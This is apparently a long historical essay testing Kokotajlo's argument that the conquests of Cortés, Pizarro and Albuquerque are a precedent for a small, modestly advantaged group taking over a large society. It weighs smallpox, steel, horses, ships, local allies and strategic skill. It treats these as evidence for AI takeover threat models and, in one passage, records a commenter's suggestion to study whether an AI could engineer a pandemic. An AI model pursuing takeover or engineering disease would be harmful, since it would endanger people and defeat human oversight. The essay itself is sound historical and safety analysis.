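| September to early December 1520 | Cortés rebuilds his coalition from Tlaxcala | Reaches Tenochtitlan, lasts about sixty days and kills Cuitlahuac |
| January 1521 | Cortés is back in the Valley of Mexico | Many warriors at Texcoco are still recovering |
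| May to August 1521 | Siege and fall of Tenochtitlan | The main outbreak is over |

Smallpox played no part in Tlaxcala's original decision to join Cortés, or in the months when he gave orders through Moctezuma. But the Mexica defeated him before the disease reached their city, and he captured the city only after the outbreak.

The historian Francis Brooks denied in 1993 that smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spaniards. McCaa argues that it did, citing several sources that do not all depend on one another, and he is almost certainly right. The annals of Tenochtitlan record that Cuitlahuac ruled for eighty days and died of the pustules while the Spaniards were in Tlaxcala. A drawing in the annals shows his shrouded body surrounded by small globes, which a nineteenth-century historian interpreted as the symbol for smallpox. Within six years of the death, Peter Martyr,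 a chronicler working in Spain, also attributed it to smallpox.

Cuitlahuac's death came at a bad time for the empire. New Mexica rulers usually raided subject towns soon after taking power to show that they could still punish disobedience, but his successor, Cuauhtemoc, had only about a month before Cortés returned. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a Spaniard who fought at the siege, testified in the early 1540s that the epidemic had killed more than a quarter of the native people and had shortened the war because so many captains and warriors died. He was then asking the Crown for a reward, and crediting smallpox with part of the victory did not help his case, so his testimony on this point is fairly persuasive.

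The disease also struck Cortés's allies, killing Maxixcatl, his strongest supporter in Tlaxcala, and several lords of Chalco. Most of the Spaniards were safe because almost everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child, and survivors were immune for life. Cortés could therefore offer to judge disputed successions. He wrote in May 1522 that many lords were dying and that their people wanted him to choose replacements. He had been appointing rulers without royal permission and needed to justify it, so he may have exaggerated their eagerness. But the vacancies were real and gave him influence on both sides of the war.

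### A mild outbreak or a catastrophe

Brooks argued that the outbreak of 1520 was "a mild attack of smallpox" like those in Europe at the time. He thought later chroniclers took their stories of mass death from Motolinía, a Franciscan friar who had shaped his account to match the ten plagues of Egypt. Others had also discounted the epidemic. McCaa notes in *Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?* (1995) that Rosenblat ignored the evidence for it and that the archaeologist William Sanders counted no major epidemic before 1540.

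McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to Brooks's argument but found that it depended on misread sources. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with Narváez, reported as early as August 1520 that smallpox had done great harm near Veracruz, about twenty years before Motolinía wrote. Motolinía told one story about the epidemic, while López de Gómara told three and Bernal Díaz five, so they cannot simply have copied him. Brooks also relied on a careless abridgement of Motolinía's work, which says that more than half the people died in most provinces. The fuller text puts the deaths at half in some provinces and a little less in others.

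Smallpox was probably deadlier in Mexico than in Spain. In Spain it mostly struck children, because most adults had already had it. In Mexico adults could catch it too, so if children made up a third of the population, the share of people dying would have been about three times as high even if each patient's chance of survival was the same. That chance was probably lower, because nobody was well enough to bring the sick food and water. The Nahuas who contributed to the Florentine Codex remembered that many people starved.

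McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 to show how much nursing can matter. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 (about 6 per cent) died. In a settlement half as large that refused care, 163 people (about 74 per cent) died. The gap is too wide to dismiss, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

McCaa concludes that between a tenth and a half of the people of central Mexico died in 1520, perhaps about 30 per cent. He makes a strong case that the epidemic was not mild, but we cannot tell from chronicles whether the toll was 20 per cent or 40. Even the top of his range is far below the losses of up to 95 per cent that some historians estimate for the whole sixteenth century.

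### What killed Huayna Capac

According to the usual account, smallpox spread overland to Peru before Pizarro arrived, killed Huayna Capac and his eldest son, Ninan Cuyochi, in about 1527, and so caused the war between Huascar and Atahualpa.

*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2004) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". The evidence consists almost entirely of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which state clearly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. The Interamerican Institute lists Cieza de León among several chroniclers who named smallpox, while others wrote of fevers or measles.

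The institute proposes bartonellosis, a South American bacterial disease that it says can cause fever and a severe rash. Sand flies spread it, and it has broken out among marching armies and large groups of labourers, both of which the Incas had. A native disease would explain why the ruler died before any Spaniard came near him. But this diagnosis is no more secure than smallpox, because both depend on the same late descriptions of symptoms.

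In July 2026 researchers published the first smallpox DNA from the colonial Americas. They tested bones from 13 people in an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in two. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that the strain split from a European branch in about 1296, which is good evidence that it came from Europe. The two people lived between 1492 and 1631, according to Live Science's *500-year-old Inca mummies prove that European colonists brought devastating smallpox*. That range is too wide to show whether smallpox had reached the Andes by 1527.

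Even if smallpox killed Huayna Capac, it was not the only cause of the war, since Inca successions were often contested. But disease may have determined when the war began. If Huayna Capac had lived ten years longer, the Spaniards would have met a ruler whom all the royal kin groups accepted. The timing was lucky for Pizarro whether or not the disease came from Europe.

The later fighting in Peru is harder to explain by smallpox. If McCaa and his co-authors are right about the documents, the first well-attested smallpox epidemic came more than twenty years after Manco's siege of Cuzco failed. Other diseases may have been spreading in the 1530s, but they did not stop Manco from gathering a huge army.

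### India, where both sides knew the disease

No virgin-soil epidemic preceded the Company's conquests. According to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*, smallpox may have existed in India for some three thousand years, and it eventually became permanent in most of the Old World. Company soldiers therefore had no special immunity to it. They were also unused to India's malaria and other fevers, which killed many of them. Admiral Watson, who had carried Clive to Bengal, died of illness in Calcutta less than two months after the battle of Plassey. High losses among Europeans gave the Company another reason to rely on sepoys.

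India shows that a small force can come to rule a large society without the help of an epidemic, and Albuquerque's capture of Asian ports shows the same for more limited conquests. But the Company began with a stronger force than the conquistadors and took far longer, so its success does not show that the conquistadors could have won as quickly without disease.

### Ten thousand to one

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that epidemics had destroyed American societies before the conquerors arrived, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with the result. He cited popular histories by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better weapons than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans were already immune to Old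 World diseases, and quinine did not protect Europeans from malaria until much later.

Kokotajlo replied that if a force with a small edge conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90 per cent of the region's strength, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. The lesson would then apply only in times of disruption, but he thought such times were common. He also argued that Europeans' failure to conquer Africa does not count against his explanation, because disease held them back. If they had stayed healthy and still failed, that would suggest their skill and technology were not enough.

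Barnett objected that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses more than 90 per cent of its power. He argued that its chain of command collapses, many survivors are blind or disabled, and people who do not understand the cause may blame one another. Another reader suggested that Barnett meant a loss of power of 99.9 per cent or more, and Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary. A 99.9 per cent loss would cut odds of 10,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which makes the conquests look far less surprising.

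Kokotajlo and Barnett were both arguing about a death toll that Mexico had not yet reached. At McCaa's rough figure of 30 per cent, the odds in Kokotajlo's calculation fall only from 10,000 to 1 to 7,000 to 1. Cortés's allies were dying too. If 100,000 allies and 100,000 defenders each lost 30 per cent, the armies would still be equal, and 900 Spaniards would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent of their own side. Barnett was also wrong about the timing, because smallpox had not reached Mexico when Cortés won his most important ally.

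His point about leadership is stronger, and it does not require a loss of 90 per cent. A sudden succession hurt an empire that relied on fear of its ruler more than the loss of Maxixcatl hurt Tlaxcala, which had four kings. This argument also has limits. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo judged Cuauhtemoc apparently as capable as the man he replaced. Motolinía wrote that smallpox killed mainly the poor and children, while the siege killed the lords. The Spaniards themselves had also killed many leading Mexica at the festival in 1520.

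Kokotajlo compared the epidemic with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans without enabling small bands of adventurers to take over European states. But the Black Death struck Europe's neighbours too, so it doesn't show what happens when newcomers are mostly immune to a disease that is killing both their enemies and their allies.

Before reading Prescott's history, Kokotajlo predicted with 80 per cent confidence that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he marked the prediction correct and thought the chance might even exceed 50 per cent, since Cortés had controlled Moctezuma for months and the revolt followed Alvarado's massacre, which might have been avoided. That is a reasonable guess, but if Cortés would have failed half the time without smallpox, the epidemic was still one of the main reasons he won,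 even though it cannot explain how he got an army.

Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to study whether an AI could engineer a pandemic, rather than to infer much from the conquerors' skill. Kokotajlo agreed that the question deserved study but still thought the conquests showed what a small advantage could achieve.

### Whether epidemics kept the Spaniards in power

The great epidemic of 1545 came after the Mixtón War, when the peoples of central Mexico had probably already lost their last realistic chance to expel the Spaniards. Earlier outbreaks, including measles in 1531 and smallpox in 1538, may have discouraged revolt, but the largest losses of the century came too late to explain how the Spaniards survived their first twenty years. In Peru, the Incas' best chance had passed by 1537. R. Alan Covey, an archaeologist quoted by CIDRAP, says census data from the 1570s indicate that the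 population fell by about half in some thirty years. Much of that loss therefore also came after 1537.

Depopulation could still have made Spanish rule harder to overthrow later. Pomar wrote in the 1580s that Texcoco, which once had some 15,000 householders, had fewer than 600 left. A community that small could not have raised the armies Texcoco sent to war in 1521. Soledad Chango, a linguist and Kichwa speaker, told CIDRAP that smallpox also killed local leaders and the people who passed on knowledge and language. Losing them would have made a revolt harder to organise.

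There is little direct evidence that this happened. Kokotajlo predicted, with 60 per cent confidence, that he would find some in Prescott, such as a ruler who considered rebellion but was too weak from disease to attempt it. He later judged the result to be somewhere between ambiguous and no, and admitted that he might have forgotten to look.

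## Weapons, horses and ships

Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but only his side had steel, horses and sailing ships. The Aztecs worked copper and a little bronze but no iron, and they had no animal large enough to ride. Premise 2 of the precedent argument is that the newcomers' advantage was modest. Kokotajlo supported it by calling the two civilisations "pretty similar" on paper, since both were medieval and feudal, but their weapons differed.

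### Steel against stone and bronze

Mexican warriors fought with spears, darts, bows, slings and wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Obsidian takes a sharper edge than steel and could cut deeply, and Tlaxcalan warriors killed two horses in their first clash with Cortés. But obsidian chips or shatters against anything hard, while a steel sword stayed usable through a long fight, and its point pierced the Mexicans' quilted cotton armor.

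Andean soldiers carried clubs, axes, slings and spears tipped with bronze or bone. According to TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, their light armour of cotton, hide and wood worked well against arrows and spears but did not stop steel. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* adds that clubs could batter a Spaniard or his horse but rarely killed either, and that steel helmets mattered most. During the siege of Cuzco in 1536, Pizarro's brother Juan could not wear his helmet because of a jaw wound, and a stone killed him.

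After Kokotajlo's talk, a questioner suggested that armour the enemy cannot pierce is a kind of godlike power, because the wearer can hurt others without being hurt. This was nearly true at Cajamarca, where no Spaniard died, but not in Mexico, where the Tlaxcalans killed about a sixth of Cortés's men in two weeks.

Guns mattered less than blades. According to PBS, Pizarro's few harquebuses (early handguns) probably frightened more people than they hurt. For the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés listed 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers, and about 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields, so only about one European in eight carried a crossbow or a gun. He also had 18 cannon, which were useful against barricades and crowded causeways, but powder ran so short that the Spaniards built a catapult, which failed. The crossbows depended on local labour. Bernal Díaz wrote that towns near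 Texcoco made more than 50,000 copper bolt heads in eight days.

### What horses could do

Foot soldiers can stop a cavalry charge by standing close together and holding long spears or pikes steady. Nobody in Mexico or Peru had ever needed to practise this, so horsemen could ride into a unit, scatter it and kill the men as they ran. Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) names horsemen's swords and lances, along with discipline and experience, as Pizarro's greatest advantages. More than half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before. John Guilmartin's *The Cutting Edge*, a study of the fighting in Peru between 1532 and 1539, also ranks steel and horses well above guns.

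The clearest test of horses in Mexico came at Otumba, a week after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan in 1520. They had lost their cannon and had only about twenty horses left when a large army caught them on the plain. Cortés and a few riders charged the enemy commander, killed him and took his standard, and the army withdrew. The Spanish accounts surely exaggerate the size of that army, but the exhausted survivors could hardly have reached Tlaxcala, as they did, without horses.

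The Incas had even less warning. Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art at SMU, told the university that the Incas at Cajamarca were overconfident and did not understand "the tactical violence of horses and metal weapons". In open country, a hundred riders could defeat thousands of people who had never faced cavalry.

### How opponents adapted

The Mexica quickly adapted to Spanish weapons and horses. In the Florentine Codex, warriors stop advancing in straight lines once they have seen how cannon shot travels, and drop to the ground when a gun is about to fire. They set stakes in pits dug for the horses and scattered boulders across a square where riders had charged. They also made lances by fixing captured Spanish swords to long poles. Cortés had borrowed a similar idea before attacking Narváez, when he ordered 300 long spears with copper heads from the people of Chinantla to use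 against Spanish cavalry.

Andean commanders used the mountains against Spanish cavalry. In November 1533 Atahualpa's soldiers attacked Hernando de Soto's horsemen on a steep slope at Vilcaconga, when the horses were tired, and killed five Spaniards before help arrived that night. Three years later Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui let relief columns ride into narrow gorges, then trapped them and rolled boulders onto them. Manco's men also threw weighted cords that tangled the horses' legs. When Hernando Pizarro attacked the stronghold of Ollantaytambo, the defenders diverted a river to flood the ground under his cavalry, and Manco appeared on a captured horse.

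These methods worked best where the defenders could choose where to fight. Neither people had time to train infantry that could hold open ground against horsemen, although the Mexica came closer than one might expect after less than two years of contact.

### Ships on a lake

Horses were of little use in Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island. Causeways joined it to the shore, and the Mexica could remove the bridges in them to trap an enemy while archers shot from canoes. Cortés saw the danger on his first visit. Hoffman writes that Cortés hurriedly built four brigantines, each with a cannon and room for 75 men, and fired the guns with the captive Moctezuma on board. The Mexica destroyed these ships when they rebelled.

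The thirteen brigantines Cortés built for the siege broke up fleets of canoes, protected the men on the causeways, carried supplies and stopped food from reaching the city. Near the end they entered the canals and shelled buildings. The Mexica drove stakes into the lake bed, lured two of the ships among the stakes and attacked from hidden canoes, but they had no vessel that could face a brigantine in open water. The fleet was the only part of the Spanish arsenal that the defenders never countered, though Cortés could not have built it, moved it or cut passages for it through the causeways without his allies.

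### Winning a battle and holding a country

In June 1520 Cortés had some 1,300 Spaniards in Tenochtitlan, with cannon and nearly a hundred horses. It was the strongest European force he had yet led, but he had to abandon the city because the Mexica had surrounded his quarters and cut off food.

The Spaniards in Cuzco had a similar problem in 1536. According to a HistoryNet article on Manco's rebellion, Hernando Pizarro sent 70 horsemen to the Yucay valley to break up the army gathering there and recapture Manco. They found the valley floor covered with soldiers. They fought well but had to hurry back because other Inca forces were closing in on Cuzco, and 70 men could not guard both the valley and the city.

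In a 1995 article, George Raudzens used the fall of Tenochtitlan to test whether military superiority caused Europe's early colonial conquests. He doubted that it did, and in later work he gave more weight to the ships that kept bringing Europeans across the ocean. He is right that better weapons don't explain lasting rule well, but without them there would have been no survivors at Otumba for later ships to reinforce.

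The Incas had ruled millions of people without steel or horses. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the ethnic Incas at about 100,000 in an empire of 8 to 10 million, or one for every 80 to 100 subjects. Hoffman reports that Spanish America in the 1570s had about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry and 8 to 10 million Native Americans, or one for every 50 to 70. The Spaniards could govern when so outnumbered because they took over tribute and labour systems that had already allowed a few people to rule many.

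### Albuquerque's ports

In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards had kinds of weapons their opponents lacked. Around the Indian Ocean, Albuquerque fought people who had steel, horses and gunpowder, and Kokotajlo notes that in several battles they had more cannon than he did. His campaigns are therefore a better test of how much a modest technological advantage helps a conqueror.

| Date | Port | Outcome | What decided it |
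|---|---|---|---|
| 1507–08 | Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf | Agreed to pay tribute, but Albuquerque had to leave | His guns defeated a larger fleet in the harbour; three of his captains then deserted |
| January 1510 | Calicut, in south-west India | The Portuguese retreated | They scattered to plunder the palace, and defenders attacked them in narrow lanes |
| Early 1510 | Goa, in western India | Taken almost without a fight, lost in May | A local ally chose the moment; the army of Bijapur, which owned the port, then came back |
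| November 1510 | Goa | Retaken and kept | An assault by about 1,500 Portuguese while Bijapur had a new, young ruler |
| July–August 1511 | Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula | Taken and kept | Two landings and a fight for the bridge that joined the two halves of the city |
| March 1513 | Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea | The attack failed | Scaling ladders broke, and the Portuguese could not breach the walls |
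| 1515 | Hormuz | Taken and kept | Albuquerque had the minister who controlled its king killed |

Albuquerque's largest advantage was at sea. Portuguese ships were strong enough to carry heavy guns and fire them repeatedly, while most of the merchant ships they met were lightly built and poorly armed. The region's great land empires taxed farmers more than shipping and seldom kept large navies. Albuquerque's predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, won the most important naval battle of these years, at Diu in 1509, against a fleet from Egypt and its Indian allies.

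The Portuguese had less of an advantage on land. At Malacca they were outnumbered nearly twenty to one, by Hoffman's figures, and turned back war elephants with pikes, but similar Portuguese troops died in the streets of Calicut. Once they held a port, they built a European-style fortress that ships could supply. In 1568 the garrison at Malacca and its local allies held their fortress against a Muslim force ten times their combined size.

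The Portuguese also had help from local partners. Timoji, a Hindu sea captain who raided shipping from the port of Honavar, persuaded Albuquerque to attack Goa in 1510. He knew that its garrison was weak and that many of its Hindu inhabitants resented their Muslim rulers, and he supplied men and food. Albuquerque rewarded him with a share in running the territory. At Malacca, Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with the sultan lent boats to the Portuguese.

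Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden, so Kokotajlo is wrong to say that he had completed his plan to conquer the strategic ports by 1513. Because Aden held out, Asian merchants could still send spices to Europe through the Red Sea. Albuquerque's record supports a narrower form of premise 2. A modest edge in ships, with local help, was enough to take and keep ports, but nothing he did suggests that the same advantages could have given Portugal control of Bijapur.

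### Drilled infantry in India

By the 1740s European soldiers carried flintlock muskets with bayonets, so the same man could shoot and hold off cavalry. They drilled until they could fire in turn, so that some muskets were always loaded. Light field guns moved with them and fired bags of small shot at close range.

In 1746 a French force of about a thousand, mostly sepoys, met some 10,000 men of the nawab of the Karnatak at the Adyar river near Madras. The French force crossed the river under fire, shot a volley and charged with the bayonet, and the larger army broke. Indian armies had long relied on cavalry and on heavy guns that moved and fired slowly. For a few years, a small drilled force could defeat a much larger army that it would previously have had little hope of beating.

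Indian rulers copied European military methods. Mir Qasim began to form drilled battalions in Bengal soon after he became nawab in 1760, put Armenian and European officers in charge of them and made muskets and cannon at Monghyr. His troops fought the Company hard in 1763. In 1784 the Maratha chief Mahadji Sindhia hired Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy, and gave him money to build an infantry corps, which defeated large Rajput cavalry forces in 1790. At Assaye in 1803 the infantry and guns of Sindhia's successor inflicted more than 1,500 casualties on a much smaller British army. The British, in turn, were so impressed by Mysore's iron-cased rockets that they developed their own.

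The Company's best period for winning against long odds lasted less than twenty years. Indian rulers who copied European methods by hiring European officers risked losing those officers in a war with Europeans. But by 1803 the difference in weapons was small, and the Company's greater income mattered more.

### Hoffman's tournament

Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, before industry had spread much beyond Britain, and 84 per cent in 1914. Hoffman, an economic historian, asks why Europeans gained this control when China had invented gunpowder and states across Asia used it expertly. He said in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

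Constant warfare is not a sufficient explanation for him. Eighteenth-century India had constant warfare, and its rulers adopted new weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from the West. His answer, summarised in the abstract of *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, is that European rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament. A simplified version of the model has two rulers who compete for a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army or navy, then chooses how many military resources *z* to mobilise. Each unit costs him *c*, which includes the political trouble of raising taxes. His chance of winning equals his share of the resources, so the first ruler's expected gain is:

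*P* × *z*₁ / (*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

If both fight and each chooses his best response to the other, together they mobilise *P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). The ruler with the higher cost, *c*₂, can expect to gain *P* × (*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*. If that is negative, he stays out and there is no war. The table uses invented numbers, with *P* = 100 and *b* = 5.

| Cost per unit for the two rulers | Weaker or equal ruler's expected gain | Resources used in war |
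|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 and 9 | −4 | None, because he stays out |

Armies improve by trial and error, so they learn faster when rulers put more resources into war. In the first two rows the rulers are equally willing to fight, but the pair with low costs put in five times as much. For gunpowder weapons to improve, rulers must also put those resources into them and be able to copy each other's improvements. Western Europe met all these conditions for centuries. China was often much stronger than its neighbours, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Japan had no internal rivals left to fight after its unification around 1600. India belongs in the second row, which fits the trouble Mysore and the Marathas had raising revenue.

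Hoffman supports the model with evidence from trade. From the sixteenth century Europeans exported guns to the rest of the world, and Asian rulers hired European experts. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries handguns were cheaper relative to other goods in Europe than in Asia. He also cites work suggesting that Europe's lead was smaller. Chinese soldiers fired in volleys two centuries before Europeans did, the Ottomans may have been barely behind Europe until the late seventeenth century, and in 1700 European infantry drill was no better than Chinese drill.

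### Sharman's objection

In the standard account that Hoffman builds on, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers to create larger, better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them. Kinkel's 2019 review of *Empires of the Weak* dates this "military revolution" to 1450–1750. In the book, J. C. Sharman, a Cambridge professor of international relations, argues that the military revolution has little to do with European expansion. The New York Journal of Books review says Sharman seems not to have read Hoffman but might have been refuting him.

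Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. Cortés had no large drilled army and no state bureaucracy. Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded because they found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful non-Western states. In 1690 the Company had to ask the Mughal emperor's pardon and pay a fine after losing its war against him. The Portuguese settled at Macau with the permission of Chinese officials and paid them rent. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* notes that the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building vast land empires in the same centuries.

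Hoffman accepts that local allies were crucial, and counts some 75,000 of them beside Cortés's 904 Europeans at the siege. But he argues that they joined Cortés because they could not defeat the Aztecs without him, and he takes their choice as evidence of the power of Cortés's weapons. In his view, every society had divisions, including the Spaniards' own, and a tiny force could exploit them only if it looked likely to win.

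This account fits Tlaxcala well, which had fought the Spaniards and seen what they could do to an enemy line. It is too strong as a general rule, because the Mexica had overthrown Azcapotzalco without European help, and some lake cities joined Cortés after a defeat.

Mexico and Peru also give little support to Hoffman's tournament argument. Hoffman counts swords, lances, training and supply as part of "gunpowder technology", but he acknowledges that blades were common across Eurasia and that Japanese swords impressed Europeans. An Ottoman force with horses and steel would have had much the same advantage at Cajamarca. Sharman is therefore right that Pizarro did not need the latest European methods, but this does not show that his weapons were unimportant. An essay on the Hall of Maat website criticises scholars who avoid admitting that Europeans had a technical advantage. One of these scholars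 had suggested that, with better luck for Cuauhtemoc, the Aztecs might have modernised as Japan did in the nineteenth century. The Aztecs would first have had to learn to smelt iron while Spanish ships kept arriving.

Hoffman's model fits better than Sharman's account at sea, where European gunnery kept improving, and in India in the 1740s and 1750s, when drilled infantry was new. Sharman's account fits better for most of Asia before 1750. It also fits Africa, where, as Hoffman concedes, the Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola.

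## Strategic skill, tested against expeditions that failed

Most Spanish captains in the Americas had steel swords and horses, but very few conquered an empire. Premise 3 of the precedent argument attributes the successes mainly to skill in using local divisions. "Skill" can mean a leader's talent, his experience of earlier conquests, better information than his opponents, or a willingness to break rules they expected him to keep. Failed expeditions test all of these, because a skill the losers also had cannot explain who won.

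### Talent and experience

Kokotajlo gave talent little weight as an explanation for the conquests, because he thought it too unlikely that one small region had produced so many exceptional commanders at the same time. The commanders' later careers support him. In 1524 Cortés marched to Honduras with about 3,000 native soldiers and porters. Hunger killed many of them, and while he was away officials in Mexico City declared him dead and seized his property. In the 1530s he tried to settle Baja California but gave up.

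*Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013) opens with Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, a lawyer who was 27 when he led an expedition into the highlands of Colombia in 1536. He and his men collected about 200,000 pesos of gold there. More than thirty years later, with far more experience, he led another expedition. Nearly 500 Spaniards, 1,500 native people and hundreds of Africans died on it, and Quesada was in debt when he died.

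The evidence suggests that experience explains Spanish success better than talent does. Spaniards had practised conquest in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean for decades before Cortés landed in Mexico. In 1482 they captured a ruler of Gran Canaria, who then helped them against other islanders. In 1503 the governor of Hispaniola, Nicolás de Ovando, visited a chiefdom whose leaders had gathered to welcome him. His men trapped the chiefs in a house and burned it, and he later hanged their ruler, Anacaona.

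Cortés reached Hispaniola the following year, so he almost certainly knew the story. The Kirkus review of Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* describes him as a shrewd politician who had gained power and influence during eight years in Cuba. Pizarro had spent about thirty years in the Americas before he went to Cajamarca. In 1510 his commander left him in charge of a starving settlement on the coast of what is now Colombia.

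In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, as quoted by SuperSummary, Restall concludes that Cortés and Pizarro "were not original in their decisions and actions". If he is right, they were applying methods that many Spaniards knew. That supports Kokotajlo's view that experience gave the newcomers an advantage over people who had never met them. But it makes experience a poor explanation of why some Spaniards succeeded and others failed. Narváez had helped to conquer Jamaica and Cuba before he came to arrest Cortés, and Hernando de Soto had fought in Central America since his teens.

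### Interpreters and information

Cortés found his most valuable interpreter by accident. He had sailed with Melchor, a Maya fisherman whom an earlier expedition had kidnapped. In March 1519 Melchor deserted in Tabasco, on the Gulf coast, and, according to Bernal Díaz, urged the local people to attack. By then Cortés also had Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya since a shipwreck in 1511. Aguilar spoke Maya but not Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

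After a battle in Tabasco, the local lords gave the Spaniards twenty women. One of them, Malintzin, had grown up speaking Nahuatl and had learned Maya as a slave. Cortés gave her to one of his captains and did not realise she could interpret until Moctezuma's envoys arrived and Aguilar could not understand them. From then on Cortés spoke to Aguilar in Spanish, Aguilar spoke to Malintzin in Maya, and she spoke to the envoys in Nahuatl. She soon learned Spanish herself.

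Díaz thought the Spaniards could not have understood the country without Malintzin, Cortés's interpreter. The Tlaxcalan painters of the Lienzo put her at the centre of many of the meetings they showed, though Cortés barely mentioned her in his letters. He used her well, but he had done nothing to find her. Without her he could still have fought, but he would have had great difficulty learning who resented whom or negotiating with Tlaxcala.

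Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with no interpreter, although his treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, had warned him against it. De Soto was luckier when he landed there in 1539, because he found Juan Ortiz, a Spaniard who had lived among the people of Florida for about eleven years. As the expedition moved inland, messages had to pass through several languages before they reached Ortiz. He died in the winter of 1541–42, and a Portuguese member of the expedition wrote that Ortiz's replacement took a whole day to find out what Ortiz could have learned in four words, and often got it backwards.

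Pizarro relied less on luck for his interpreters. On an earlier voyage his men had taken several boys from the coast, and he had some of them taught Spanish years before he met Atahualpa. Spaniards had been kidnapping people to train as interpreters since Columbus's first voyage, so Pizarro need not have learned this from the conquest of Mexico.

Kokotajlo wondered why no local ruler turned the newcomers against each other. A reader of his post suggested that Malintzin made this harder for the Mexica, since most conversations had to go through her. Moctezuma still tried to divide the Spaniards when Narváez landed in 1520. He and Narváez exchanged messages, according to Díaz with the help of Spaniards who had deserted Cortés and knew some Nahuatl, but Cortés defeated Narváez before anything came of it.

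The Mexica were also well informed about Cortés's movements. Moctezuma's messengers brought him painted reports of the ships, horses and guns soon after the landing. But he had no comparable account of what Spaniards had done to their hosts in the Caribbean. Kokotajlo thought that if the Aztecs had spent twenty years as invisible observers in Spain and Hispaniola, they would have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions.

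The Maya of Yucatán come closest to a real test of Kokotajlo's expectation that better-informed opponents would do better. In 1517, two years before Cortés reached Mexico, the people of Champotón killed about half of a Spanish party of some 110 men. Gonzalo Guerrero, who had survived the same shipwreck as Aguilar, had married into a Maya community and refused to leave. Spanish writers later claimed that he taught the Maya how to fight Spaniards, though the writers may have wanted someone to blame. The Spaniards needed three attempts and nearly twenty years to take northern Yucatán. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation, but Yucatán also had little gold, so it attracted fewer Spaniards than Mexico or Peru.

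### Broken promises

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a reader cited Jared Diamond's argument that the conquistadors succeeded by doing things outside their opponents' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and kidnapping him. Another reader replied that the Incas understood deception, and that European kings had fallen into ambushes too.

The second reader has the better case, because treachery was familiar in both the Inca and Mexica empires. If Atahualpa's captors told the truth, he had planned to seize them first. According to one Mexica tradition, agents of Azcapotzalco had murdered a ruler of Tenochtitlan a century before Cortés arrived.

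The newcomers probably had less to lose from treachery. A Mexican king who murdered a guest had to go on living beside the guest's relatives and allies, while Cortés had no such neighbours when he arrived. Nobody in Mexico could check his claim to be the envoy of a great king who would send more men, and the next large Spanish force to land had in fact come to arrest him. Broken promises could also work on people who knew the newcomers. Umichand had dealt with the Company for years when Clive deceived him with a false treaty.

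Breaking promises also put the conquistadors in danger. Manco had cooperated with the Pizarro brothers until they imprisoned him and demanded more gold, and his revolt nearly destroyed them. The Pizarros' treatment of Manco and the massacre at the festival of Toxcatl in Tenochtitlan are both strong evidence against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors knew which outrages local people would tolerate.

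### Errors and rescues

When Cortés left Tenochtitlan in May 1520 to fight Narváez, he put Pedro de Alvarado in charge of roughly a hundred men. The Mexica were celebrating Toxcatl, one of their main festivals, with Spanish permission. Alvarado's men blocked the exits from the temple courtyard and killed hundreds of people, many of them nobles and experienced warriors. Moctezuma's captivity had kept the city fairly quiet until the massacre set off a revolt.

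Cortés made another serious mistake on his return. The markets had closed and his men were short of food, so he released Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac to reopen them. Cuitlahuac took command of the revolt instead. When the Spaniards fled, they had one portable bridge for several gaps in the causeway, and it stuck at the first. Some of the men drowned because they were carrying too much gold.

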